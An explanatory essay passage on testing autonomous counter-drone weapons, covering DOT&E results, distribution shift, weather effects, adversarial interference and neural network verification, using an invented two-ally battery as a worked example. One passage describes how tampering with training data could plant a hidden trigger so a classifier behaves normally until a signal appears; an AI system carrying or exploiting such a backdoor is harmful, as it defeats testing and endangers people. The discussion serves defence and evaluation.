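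Reuters did not report how many runs the boats had made, so the two accidents don't give a failure rate. Two in 10 runs would be a disaster, but two in 3,000 might be respectable for a prototype. The accidents do show that systems can fail where two companies' software connects, which matters to allies who each supply part of a system.

A US Army trial of the Indirect Fire Protection Capability comes closer to the invented battery. The system is a launcher, linked to a radar and a command post, that defends bases against drones and cruise missiles. Soldiers tried it at a range in New Mexico from July to November 2024. *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* gives the results. It comes from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently judges whether American weapons work. The Army had planned a large set of simulated engagements,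 but it had not accredited the missile simulation for that use, and in most of the engagements the simulation failed to produce a missile flight. The Army also cancelled a live test with several targets. DOT&E therefore had only two live missile tests from which to judge effectiveness.

Even if both missiles had performed exactly as designed, two successes in two attempts would show only that reliability was at least 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The crews completed only 22 of 52 planned reloads before hydraulic leaks disabled the cranes. DOT&E concluded that the soldiers had shown they could defeat some of the intended threats and asked for more live testing. The Army nevertheless sent prototypes to South Korea in the 2025 fiscal year, before the full operational test. That may have been sensible, since South Korea faces a real threat and a partly tested defence can be better than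 none, but a host country in that position receives a weapon whose performance is not yet known.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers ships, aircraft and radios as well as air defence. Of the 11 systems whose effectiveness it could assess, DOT&E found 4 effective (36 per cent), compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. It found 3 of 13 suitable (23 per cent), meaning reliable, available and safe enough for soldiers to use, compared with 48 per cent before. The drop in effectiveness could easily be chance, because 11 systems drawn at the old rate would do that badly about one time in five. The drop in suitability is less likely to be chance, because 13 systems drawn at the old rate would do that badly about one time in seventeen. DOT&E found a version of Aegis, the combat system that US warships use to track and shoot down missiles, unsuitable because of its low reliability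 and availability. It also judged only 16 of 26 test programmes adequate.

Counter-drone trials have lacked common definitions. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who leads the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, told Defense One that various parts of the department ran 67 tests between September and December 2025, and that officials could not see the data in a way that allowed informed comparisons (*The Pentagon replicated a Ukrainian-style drone attack in Florida*, 2026). If ten of those tests had each flown 300 drones at the same product and recorded misses the same way, the results would have added up to 3,000 trials. For the most promising technologies, the task force has used performance data from Ukraine instead of the department's own tests. Combat data has the advantage of a real enemy, but nobody controls the conditions and a crew may never learn what it missed.

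The task force has since written common testing rules. The Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria* (2026) announced guidelines in March 2026, and the task force later released the rules in full. It has also tried the Bumblebee, an interceptor drone with new software that lets it find and ram small drones by itself. Janes reports that US Army Rangers launched it at small target drones in Georgia in July 2026. Defense Daily's *Development Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reports that officials said the software was improving but not ready for production.

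### The cut to the Pentagon's test office

The office that produced most of these figures is now much smaller. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth signed a memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that limited DOT&E to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and ended its contractor support within a week. GAO, Congress's audit office, studied the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Before the memo DOT&E had 126 authorised civilian posts, of which Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 were filled. By September 2025 it was back up to 45.

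Hegseth's memo cited an internal review that had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. It promised savings of more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he made the broader argument: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This argument has some merit. A base waiting two years for a fully tested counter-drone battery has to do without one in the meantime, and test reports will not count any deaths that result from the delay.

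Fielding systems early makes sense as a way of learning only if somebody keeps counting failures afterwards, and the cut fell on the staff who do this. DOT&E staff told GAO that they were now responsible for more programmes than before, some outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing or been cancelled, while DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. In February 2026 the list covered 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track buying route. The office also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

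GAO found a higher risk of hidden faults but did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. The 2025 test results cannot settle the question either, because the cut came eight months into that fiscal year. Outsiders may find it harder to judge later years. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the web links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. The Pentagon called this an operational security measure. An ally in State B's position had few other independent sources on an American weapon it was thinking of buying.

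### Who chooses the error rate and who lives with it

Statistical methods cannot determine which error rate the allies should accept. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of a 5 per cent error rate, which may be tolerable in software that gives recommendations but intolerable in software that controls a lethal weapon. American policy leaves the choice to officials. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for "sufficient confidence" that failures are unlikely and limited in their effects, and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. DOT&E evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the testing standards.

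The balance between the invented battery's two kinds of error depends largely on its classifier's threshold. Suppose that at the present setting the battery misses one hostile drone every two years and wrongly flags 10 harmless objects a year. A stricter setting might cut the wrongful flags to one a year but let two hostile drones through. State A's engineers, none of whom lives under the battery, could make that change in an afternoon. Drones that get through hit State B's land, as does most of the debris from wrongful shots, so State B's farmers and pilots bear nearly all the consequences of both errors. A pilot from the neighbouring state who strays across the border risks being wrongly shot at but gets no protection from the battery.

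State B should therefore have the final say on the threshold, and the allies should write the limit as a number of wrongful shots a year. With this traffic, a limit of 0.01 per cent would allow about 100 wrongful shots a year across 100 batteries if the crews stopped none of them, but the percentage sounds negligible to a minister.

### Would a soldier do better?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine has no fear or anger, and it can hold its fire where a soldier would shoot to survive. Some governments make a related claim. In a March 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the United States said that automated targeting functions can let weapons strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". If this is true of a particular weapon, insisting on human control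 of it would lead to more deaths, so the claim needs proper testing.

The test would have to give soldiers and the machine the same task, with the same objects, firing rules and time limits. Someone who knows what each object really was should count both wrongful shots and hostile objects missed. It's easy to make the test unfair by accident, for example by comparing a machine's record on a clear test range with soldiers' mistakes in combat. The soldiers should also have the battery's screen and advice, because no army would deploy a crew without them.

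A trial comparing crews with machines would have to be large. If a crew fires at 0.2 per cent of harmless objects and the machine at 0.1 per cent, researchers would need to show about 23,500 harmless objects to each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. They could do this in a simulator, but soldiers who know they are in a simulator may be calmer than they would be under attack, and so may not show the weakness Arkin has in mind.

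Driving shows how hard it is to compare machines with people, even with good records. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers have about one fatal accident in 250 million kilometres. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car is no worse would take about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates that it would take 844 million miles (about 1.36 billion kilometres) to show that a car is 50 per cent better than people, with a safety factor of two. The human failure rates used in the two papers differ by a factor of about two, even though police investigate road deaths far more consistently than armies investigate wrongful shots.

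Crews and a classifier with the same average error rate can still pose different risks. Tired crews at 100 batteries make their mistakes on different nights, while 100 copies of one classifier can all make the same mistake at once. State B might reasonably prefer crews with a slightly higher average error rate if that removes the chance of every battery in the alliance firing at the same airline's new aircraft.

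The case for the machine is strongest where people cannot do the job at all, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. The alternative is then an undefended ship, so the machine can be the better choice despite a fairly high error rate. At the invented battery, the machine could easily be better than the operator in a large raid, when the operator has only 5 seconds for each drone, and worse on a quiet day, so the allies would need to compare the two separately in each situation.

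## Testing in changed conditions and under enemy interference

Every count States A and B have made so far holds only for the conditions in which they made it. Estimating reliability from clean trials assumes that next year's objects will resemble the ones in the trials. Winter, a move to another border or a new enemy drone can break that assumption even if the battery's software stays the same.

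### Why a learned classifier fails in a new place

A classifier can learn to rely on any feature that separates its labelled training examples. Suppose State A recorded its test drones over a dry hillside and its birds over a marsh. The classifier could score well by telling hillside from marsh, and more trials at the same two sites would not expose the mistake. It would then raise false alarms on State B's border, where birds also fly over hillsides.

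In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) looked for this fault using radar pictures of 40 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya trained a network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on vehicles in factory, urban and woodland settings. Other versions of the network were given only the vehicle or only the surroundings, with the rest of the picture blanked out. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

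| What the network sees | Accuracy in the training landscapes | Accuracy in new landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Surroundings only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In familiar landscapes, the network identified the right vehicle three times in four even with no vehicle in the picture. In new landscapes, hiding the surroundings raised accuracy by 8 points, so the background had been causing errors. But the version given only vehicles also did badly in those landscapes, which means the background explains only part of the drop in accuracy.

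Radar engineers have known about this shortcut since about 2004, from an older collection of images of ten military vehicles on which networks now score 99 per cent. Shaya blanked out the middle of those images and still got 73 per cent. A network already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and scored 16.8 per cent in the new landscapes. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the 40-vehicle collection, reports finding no good method for coping with changes of scene and viewing angle.

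### What can change

Sometimes an object stays the same but looks different to the sensor. A drone that recognises tanks in summer fields may meet the same tanks under snow. Engineers call this covariate shift. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) distinguishes it from semantic shift, in which entirely new kinds of object appear. This division leaves out several changes that matter a great deal in war.

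The base rate can change, for example when a battery moves from a front line to a quiet border, and this also changes what the classifier's scores mean. Suppose half of State A's training recordings showed hostile drones, and that on this mixture a score of 0.9 meant odds of nine to one that an object was hostile. Elsewhere, the odds for the same score are nine times the local odds of meeting a hostile object. In State B's peacetime airspace the local odds are 10 to 9,990, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 999, a chance of less than 1 per cent. Engineers can correct the scores if they know the new base rate, but it can change overnight, for example after a ceasefire.

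The right answer for an identical input can also change. If only the hostile army flies a certain model of drone, the battery may safely treat that model as hostile. Once State B's farmers start buying it, the same image could show a civilian drone, and better image quality will not help. Targeting from old records has the same weakness. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports that the building stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. Former officials blamed the people who maintained the data, not the AI. Better image recognition would not have helped if the record still listed the building as military.

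Unlike the weather, an enemy looks for the battery's weak points and can cause any of these changes deliberately, for instance by repainting drones or flying the model that farmers use.

### Ten per cent snow and seventy per cent snow

The invented battery's envelope forbids firing in snow. State B has long winters and asks to lift the ban, so the allies run trials. The battery catches 99 per cent of hostile drones in clear weather and 60 per cent in snow. If s is the share of drones that arrive in snow, the overall catch rate is

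0.99 × (1 − s) + 0.60 × s = 0.99 − 0.39s

| Share of drones arriving in snow | Overall catch rate | Drones let through, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the trials) | 95.1% | 5 |
| 23% | 90.0% | 10 |
| 70% (a hard winter) | 71.7% | 28 |
| 100% (an enemy who waits for snow) | 60.0% | 40 |

State A's advertised average of 95.1 per cent and State B's reported average of 71.7 per cent the following winter can both be true without any change in the software, because they combine the same two results in different proportions. The allies should therefore publish a separate result for each kind of weather. They should judge the battery by its worst result in any weather in which they allow it to fire, because an enemy can choose when to attack.

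A separate result for each condition needs enough trials in that condition. If the allies launched 100 drones, only 10 flew in snow. Catching six of those ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The trials therefore left performance in snow highly uncertain, while measuring clear-weather performance, which nobody had doubted, much more precisely.

If the ban stays and the battery switches off in snow, it would stop only about 30 of 100 drones in the hard winter, compared with 72 if it kept firing. Keeping the ban makes sense only if the battery would fire at many more harmless objects in snow, or if soldiers can take over while it is off. To show with the usual confidence that the battery wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless objects in snow, the allies would have to observe 2,995 of them. With snow on 70 per cent of days in a three-month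 winter, that would take nearly two winters even if birds and aircraft flew as often as in clear weather.

### What weather does to real detectors

In the closest published experiment, *Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) used a game engine to draw the same drone on the same flight path in different weather, so any difference in the result came from the weather. Averaged over several detectors, snow raised the share of missed drones by 15.8 percentage points and fog raised it by 12.7, while false alarms hardly changed. Falling leaves added false alarms but few misses. If the battery's camera behaved in the same way, State B would have a good case for lifting the ban.

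These were drawings, however. The same researchers found almost no visible rain, snow or fog in collections of real drone pictures, so they could not check the result against a real winter. Adding their drawn weather to the training data reduced misses by 4.4 points on one real collection and made little difference on another. Measuring how a detector performs in a blizzard will probably require footage of a real one.

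Testing only in good and very bad weather can also mislead testers. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, added ten densities of artificial fog to real videos. A camera-based detector found 91.9 per cent of drones in clear air but only 38.2 per cent at the third-lightest density, by which point about 70 per cent of the total loss had occurred. An officer who tested only clear air and thick fog and assumed a steady decline between them would greatly overrate the detector in light mist. The densities do not translate into metres of visibility, so the experiment cannot show whether the allies' 5-kilometre limit is right, but it does suggest testing just inside that limit.

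A second detector, trained on a mixture of clear and foggy pictures, did better than the first at every density of fog. But its score in clear air was 9.1 per cent lower, and in the thickest fog it was still nearly useless. Retraining a battery's detector for winter fog may therefore make it slightly worse in clear summer weather.

### New cameras, new places and new sounds

Thermal cameras work at night because they register heat instead of light, but a drone detector can still perform worse when the camera changes. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) tested detectors on recordings of the same flights at the same sites by two makes of thermal camera. Detectors were scored from 0 to 1 on a standard measure that combines missed drones with false alarms. On images from the first camera, a detector trained on that camera scored 0.690, and one trained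 on the second camera scored 0.459. On images from the second camera, the scores were almost equal, at 0.625 for the detector trained on it and 0.614 for the one trained on the first. An ally that finds software moves easily from one camera to another therefore cannot rely on it moving back as easily.

On the largest collection in the study, every detector missed more than 40 per cent of drones. One detector missed 12 per cent over water and 68 per cent in urban areas, and its miss rate rose from 38 to 65 per cent when drones were about as warm as their background. It also repeatedly labelled aircraft as drones. These figures are for single pictures, and a battery that follows an object through many pictures has more chances to detect it. But if a drone stays in front of a warm wall, the detector may miss it in every picture for the same reason.

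Microphones can also detect drones, and they do not depend on light or heat. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) describes a listening system set to raise an alarm in 1 per cent of drone-free seconds. With familiar equipment and drones, it recognised 92 per cent of one-second drone recordings. With other microphones, drones and places, it recognised 78 per cent. Altering the training recordings to imitate different microphones, background noise and rotor speeds raised this to 82.5 per cent, an average that includes two collections on which the system scored over 98 per cent and one on which it scored only 66 per cent. Even the 1 per cent setting allows up to 36 false alarms an hour, and the system works well only out to about 150 metres, which a fast attack drone covers in three seconds.

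Choosing the software that performs best at home also does not guarantee the best choice for another country. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection using cameras on drones and ground robots, found that the ranking of the detectors changed with the terrain and that larger models did not reliably do better. If State A tests five classifiers on its own range and sends State B the one that performs best, another of the five may work better on State B's terrain.

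### Confident and wrong

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described in December 2021. Engineers had trained an experimental targeting program on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. They then tested it on data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not say how many images were used. Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, the test cannot show which change caused the errors.

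Five years later, a change in viewing angle alone could still sharply reduce accuracy. In a separate experiment, Shaya trained networks on radar pictures from some angles and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help.

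Shaya also trained the network with pictures from the test angle for all but a few vehicles. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 per cent, against 22.4 per cent when no vehicle had such pictures. The network mostly labelled them as one of the vehicles it had seen from that angle. Armies are likely to have similarly uneven data, since they can photograph their own equipment from every side but have limited pictures of the enemy's. Their software could then mistake enemy vehicles for familiar ones.

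A confidence score gives no warning of an unfamiliar object because it only compares the available labels. If an object looks slightly more like a drone than like a bird or an aircraft, the score for "drone" can be high even though the object looks like none of them. There is also little public evidence of how armed forces' own systems perform when conditions worsen. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, the Maven targeting system identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The data are two years old, and the report gives no figure for analysts in the same weather.

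### Can the battery notice that something is unfamiliar?

Engineers can add software that compares new inputs with the training data and flags differences. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested such tools on aerial photographs. They trained networks on one collection and then showed them two others. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 per cent, so the tools had a real change to detect.

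Tools that judged one photograph at a time were fast, but when set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs, they also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of the familiar ones. A battery with such a tool would refer more than 8,000 of its 10,000 objects a year to the crew, who would soon ignore the tool. A less sensitive setting would refer fewer objects to the crew but miss more of the changes.

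Tools that compared a batch of 16, 32 or 64 photographs with the training data did much better, and larger batches generally helped. But the battery sees only about 27 objects a day, so it would need 14 hours to collect 16 photographs and more than two days to collect 64. That is fast enough to detect a seasonal change, such as the arrival of geese in autumn, but too slow to help against a drone that will reach the battery in 100 seconds. A weather station would be a better way for the allies to detect snow.

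Even when a detector correctly flags an unfamiliar picture, it gives little indication of the cause. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), existing detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures well but are poor at distinguishing one kind of unfamiliar picture from another. In those experiments, which used small everyday photographs, the detectors rated pictures deliberately altered to fool a classifier as more familiar than harmless pictures of butterflies. An officer who gets a flag would want to know whether sleet or an enemy trick caused it, since the officer might wait out the sleet but should warn every other battery about the trick.

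The battery's camera must find a small object in a large picture, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports that very few runtime monitors exist for that task. Most are for software that puts one label on a whole picture.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

The trial arithmetic assumes that errors happen by chance. If a battery gets one object in 10,000 wrong, the allies expect to meet such an object about once a year. An enemy who learns what these objects look like will send only those. Ordinary trials cannot measure this risk, however many are run, because the enemy chooses what to send according to what the battery gets wrong.

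Jamming, which drowns a radio or radar signal in noise, makes it hard to decide how the battery should behave when it loses contact with its officers. Under its envelope, the battery stops firing if it loses contact with both duty officers for 10 seconds. That rule protects civilians from a battery that nobody can stop, but it also lets an enemy switch the battery off by jamming the link. If the allies drop the rule, the battery will keep defending the village during jamming, but no one will be able to intervene. A buried cable between the battery and the officers is better than either option, at least while the battery stays in one place.

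False navigation signals are harder to notice than jamming because they make a receiver report a wrong position as if it were right, whereas a jammed receiver reports that it has lost its position. The interceptors' 120-second timer works in both cases. Since the battery does not move, it can also compare the position it receives with the one its crew surveyed and treat a difference as a warning.

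Decoys use up interceptors. If 4 attack drones arrive among 16 decoys that a battery cannot tell apart from them, its six interceptors will engage only 1.2 attack drones on average. Camouflage can make a system miss real targets. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in a Military Times article on the Air Force Times website that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. This is one maker's estimate, but makers seldom volunteer such a low one. Matviyuk thinks the method suits large offensives, in which vehicles are out in the open.

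Misleading patterns are changes to an object's appearance that make a classifier mislabel it, sometimes without fooling a person. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) survey research on attacks and defences. They judge training on altered examples to be the most effective defence for image software, but find that defences built against a fixed set of attacks often do worse when the attacker adapts. They recommend testing against both attackers who know everything about the software and attackers who can only observe its outputs. A state that exports batteries or puts them near a front line should plan for the well-informed attacker, since the enemy may capture a battery.

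Tampering with training data may be the hardest form of interference to detect. Someone who can add recordings to the training set might teach the classifier to behave normally except when a particular signal is present. The battery could then pass all 29,956 trials needed to support a 0.01 per cent error rate if none of them contained the signal. *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force's Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (Defense One, 2021) reported experts' warnings that more data on the battlefield gives attackers more places to interfere. The allies can keep a record of who supplied each recording, and each can hold back a test set that the other never handles. These measures make sabotage harder but might not catch a careful saboteur.

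Public measurements of these effects in combat are scarce, partly because armies have good reasons to hide them. Test methods are also still immature. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) recommend that in 2026 and 2027 Europe establish adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. They expect an open benchmark for robustness only between 2027 and 2029.

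### Approval that does not travel

Suppose State A approves the battery after trials on its own coast, and the allies then move it to State B's mountains with its software unchanged. A rule that requires new tests whenever the software changes would not apply. The allies need a rule that also requires them for a new place, season or type of enemy drone. The approval could list the conditions in which the battery passed and the number of trials in each, and permit it to fire by itself only in those conditions.

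Supporting a 95 per cent catch rate takes 59 launches without a miss, so testing in clear weather, rain, snow and fog, each by day and by night, would take 472 launches. Adding two kinds of background and two types of drone would bring the total to 1,888. No ally is likely to pay for that. The allies would have to choose the conditions that matter most and leave some of the others to the crew. Because that choice affects who will be at risk, State B's government should help to make it.

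Local trials with the launcher disabled take fewer resources. Eleven days of ordinary traffic could show that the battery's false alarm rate at its new site is below 1 per cent. That is a weak result, but the trial would expose a gross failure like the ones in Shaya's new landscapes before anyone got hurt.

Software updates make testing harder. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox", in which states buy military equipment over decades while the AI inside it must change within days or even hours. The allies need 3.6 months of traffic at one battery to support a claim that the false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. If State A sends an update every month, they will never finish testing a version before its replacement arrives. But refusing updates isn't safe either, because the enemy keeps changing its drones.

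Sofia and colleagues propose incremental certification, which means rechecking only what has changed. This suits software built in separate parts, where an engineer can replace the map display without touching the fuse. It is harder to apply to a learned classifier, because retraining on snow can alter every parameter, and the fog experiment showed an unintended loss of performance in clear air. The allies could at least replay all their old recordings through each new version, which takes hours instead of months. This would reveal lost abilities, but only in recorded conditions.

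More varied recordings would help, but the states that have them may not want to share them. State B's recordings show where its radars stand, what they fail to detect and who flies over its territory. A neighbour outside the alliance has even less reason to share, and the enemy has none. Defense One noted in its account of the Air Force test that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to collect than pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles. Artificial pictures fill part of the gap, but *SimD3* (2026), which trained detectors on artificial drones and birds, reports that carrying the results over to unfamiliar real pictures remains difficult. Agreements on sharing data might do more, if allies can settle who controls the recordings.

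### Learning from other people's wars

The easiest way to get realistic data is to use a weapon in a real war. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force relies on performance data from Ukraine, and Vision of Humanity calls the 2026 Iran war one of the first field tests of an AI-integrated military. American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in that war by 9 April.

There is a serious argument for learning this way. Ukraine's government has chosen to use these weapons, and its soldiers benefit from them. The records may also prevent mistakes elsewhere, and discarding them would help nobody if a state is going to fire the weapons anyway.

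The argument is much weaker if a state uses a weapon partly to learn from it. The people beneath it then bear a risk for the benefit of future customers without being asked. In medicine, a trial needs the patient's consent, an independent review and a rule for stopping early. A government can accept help with its own defence, but it can't consent for civilians on the other side of the front, and Iran's civilians had no say. The proportionality rule in the law of war also seems to count against such use, since better software for a later war is hardly a concrete and direct military advantage.

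So it matters whether anyone would have fired the weapon without the prospect of collecting data. Outsiders can rarely establish that, but they can ask whether the state counts its mistakes. According to Air Force Times, citing Politico, Defense Secretary Hegseth cut the US military's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 per cent in early 2026, and reduced the team that assesses civilian casualties in the Middle East from ten people to one. Without those counts, engineers learn from a war how often a weapon hits its target, but very little about whom else it kills.

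Data from a foreign war also reflects that war's terrain, equipment and people. Some groups will be rare in any collection, and an average error rate can hide how often the system misjudges them. Suppose 50 of the 9,990 harmless objects that the battery sees in a year are home-built light aircraft, which State B's poorer farmers fly and which hardly appear in State A's recordings. The battery wrongly flags 5 per cent of them and 0.05 per cent of everything else. It therefore makes about 7.5 wrongful flags a year, a rate of 0.075 per cent, which meets a limit of 0.1 per cent. Yet a third of those flags fall on the light aircraft, which make up half a per cent of the harmless traffic, and a farmer who flies past 20 times a year can expect to be flagged once.

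The danger is greater for weapons that aim at people. In some rural areas civilians routinely carry rifles, and a classifier trained where only soldiers carry them would treat these civilians as soldiers. Separate error limits for each group would expose such faults, but setting them requires recordings of its members. To protect a community that is poorly represented in the training data, an army would have to watch it more closely. The community might reasonably distrust this protection, since the same recordings would make the weapon better at finding its members.

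## Verifying behaviour that tests cannot cover

State B's government might accept every trial result so far and still worry about untested situations. Suppose engineers distinguish 8 kinds of weather, 20 kinds of object, 24 viewing angles (one every 15 degrees), 10 kinds of clutter and 10 things the enemy might be doing, such as jamming or launching decoys. That makes 384,000 combinations. Supporting a 95 per cent success rate for each combination takes 59 trials without a failure, so covering them all would take about 22.7 million trials, or 620 years at 100 a day.

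Engineers often choose trials so that every pair of conditions occurs together at least once. As few as 480 flights would do that here, because the two longest lists have 24 and 20 entries. These trials can expose a fault caused by one or two conditions, but they may miss one that needs three, such as an error that appears only when a crop-sprayer flies head-on out of a low sun. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, states in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) that testing AI in every foreseeable operating condition is infeasible and cannot replace careful development. For some rules, however, engineers can use a mathematical proof instead of trials.

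### How a proof works

A trial checks one input, while a proof covers every input in a chosen region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. Engineers choose the region and a property that the neural network's output must have throughout it. A program called a verifier then searches the region for a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property. The verifier may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time without determining whether the property holds.

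A toy network shows how a verifier can prove a property for infinitely many inputs. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative number into zero. Suppose one such unit receives x, another receives −x, and the network adds their outputs. The verifier has to check whether the output stays at or below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2, but this bound is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then splits the range in two. When x is zero or positive, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is x. When x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is −x. The sum is at most 1 in both cases, so the property holds for every x in the range. If the engineers had required an output of at most 0.8, the search would have found a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

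In the worst case, a network with n such units has 2^n cases to examine. For 300 units that is a 91-digit number, so a useful verifier has to rule out most cases without checking them individually.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The best-known real example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which checked a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers had replaced a table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small neural networks of 300 units each. Each network takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Certifiers had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out a fault in an encounter that was not simulated.

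The researchers tried to prove ten properties. Two required that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, and the verifier proved both for all 42 networks checked. It proved a property about distant, slower aircraft for 41 of 45 networks, after about 110 hours of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. It also found a fault after 11 hours, an input for which one network's output differed from the table the network was meant to replace. The researchers planned to retrain that network.

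Another of the ten properties was itself wrong. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are built to favour repeating their previous advice. Engineers can therefore prove or disprove a property that does not describe the behaviour they need. The proofs also covered only the advice, leaving to later work the question of whether aircraft that follow it stay apart.

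### What verifiers can handle now

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the results of an annual contest between verifiers. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those the 2017 verifier had failed to settle, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The runner-up, which two developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude writing the code, settled 3,108.

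The entrants voted on which problems to include, so these totals are not a success rate for networks in general. The winner's results also varied widely by type of problem.

| Networks checked | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor object recognition when the camera moves slightly | 93 | 6 | 1 |
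| Image classifiers chosen to include hard cases | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Road-sign recognition | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The second row shows that a verifier can sometimes handle a very large network. The size of the input region can matter more than the size of the network. In the indoor problems, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, but the mast holding the battery's camera might sway by centimetres in the wind. Two of the three road-sign networks read more than 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, yet the winning verifier could not prove a single property of them.

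Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back an answer with a valid counterexample. Rounding causes some of these problems, because a counterexample close to the limit may hold on one computer and fail on another. State B should therefore run two unrelated verifiers and check any counterexample on the computer inside the battery. The contest's organisers want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

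### Why nobody can write "never engage a civilian aircraft"

The ACAS Xu inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed, so engineers can describe a dangerous encounter by setting limits on them. The battery's classifier instead receives pixels and radar returns. To state the rule about civilian aircraft, someone would have to define a set of inputs that includes every possible picture of a civilian aircraft and no picture of a hostile one. A formula that did this would be a perfect classifier, and the allies could use it instead of the network.

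Engineers can state a weaker property called robustness. They take one picture that a person has labelled "light aircraft" and prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's label. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) classes robustness as a geometric property, one that does not depend on what the data might mean. If the network mistakes that aircraft for a drone, the proof shows only that it makes the same mistake on nearly identical pictures. The proof also covers only tiny changes. One group of contest problems allowed each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range. If the aircraft moves sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from dark wing to bright sky, which is a much larger change than the proof covers.

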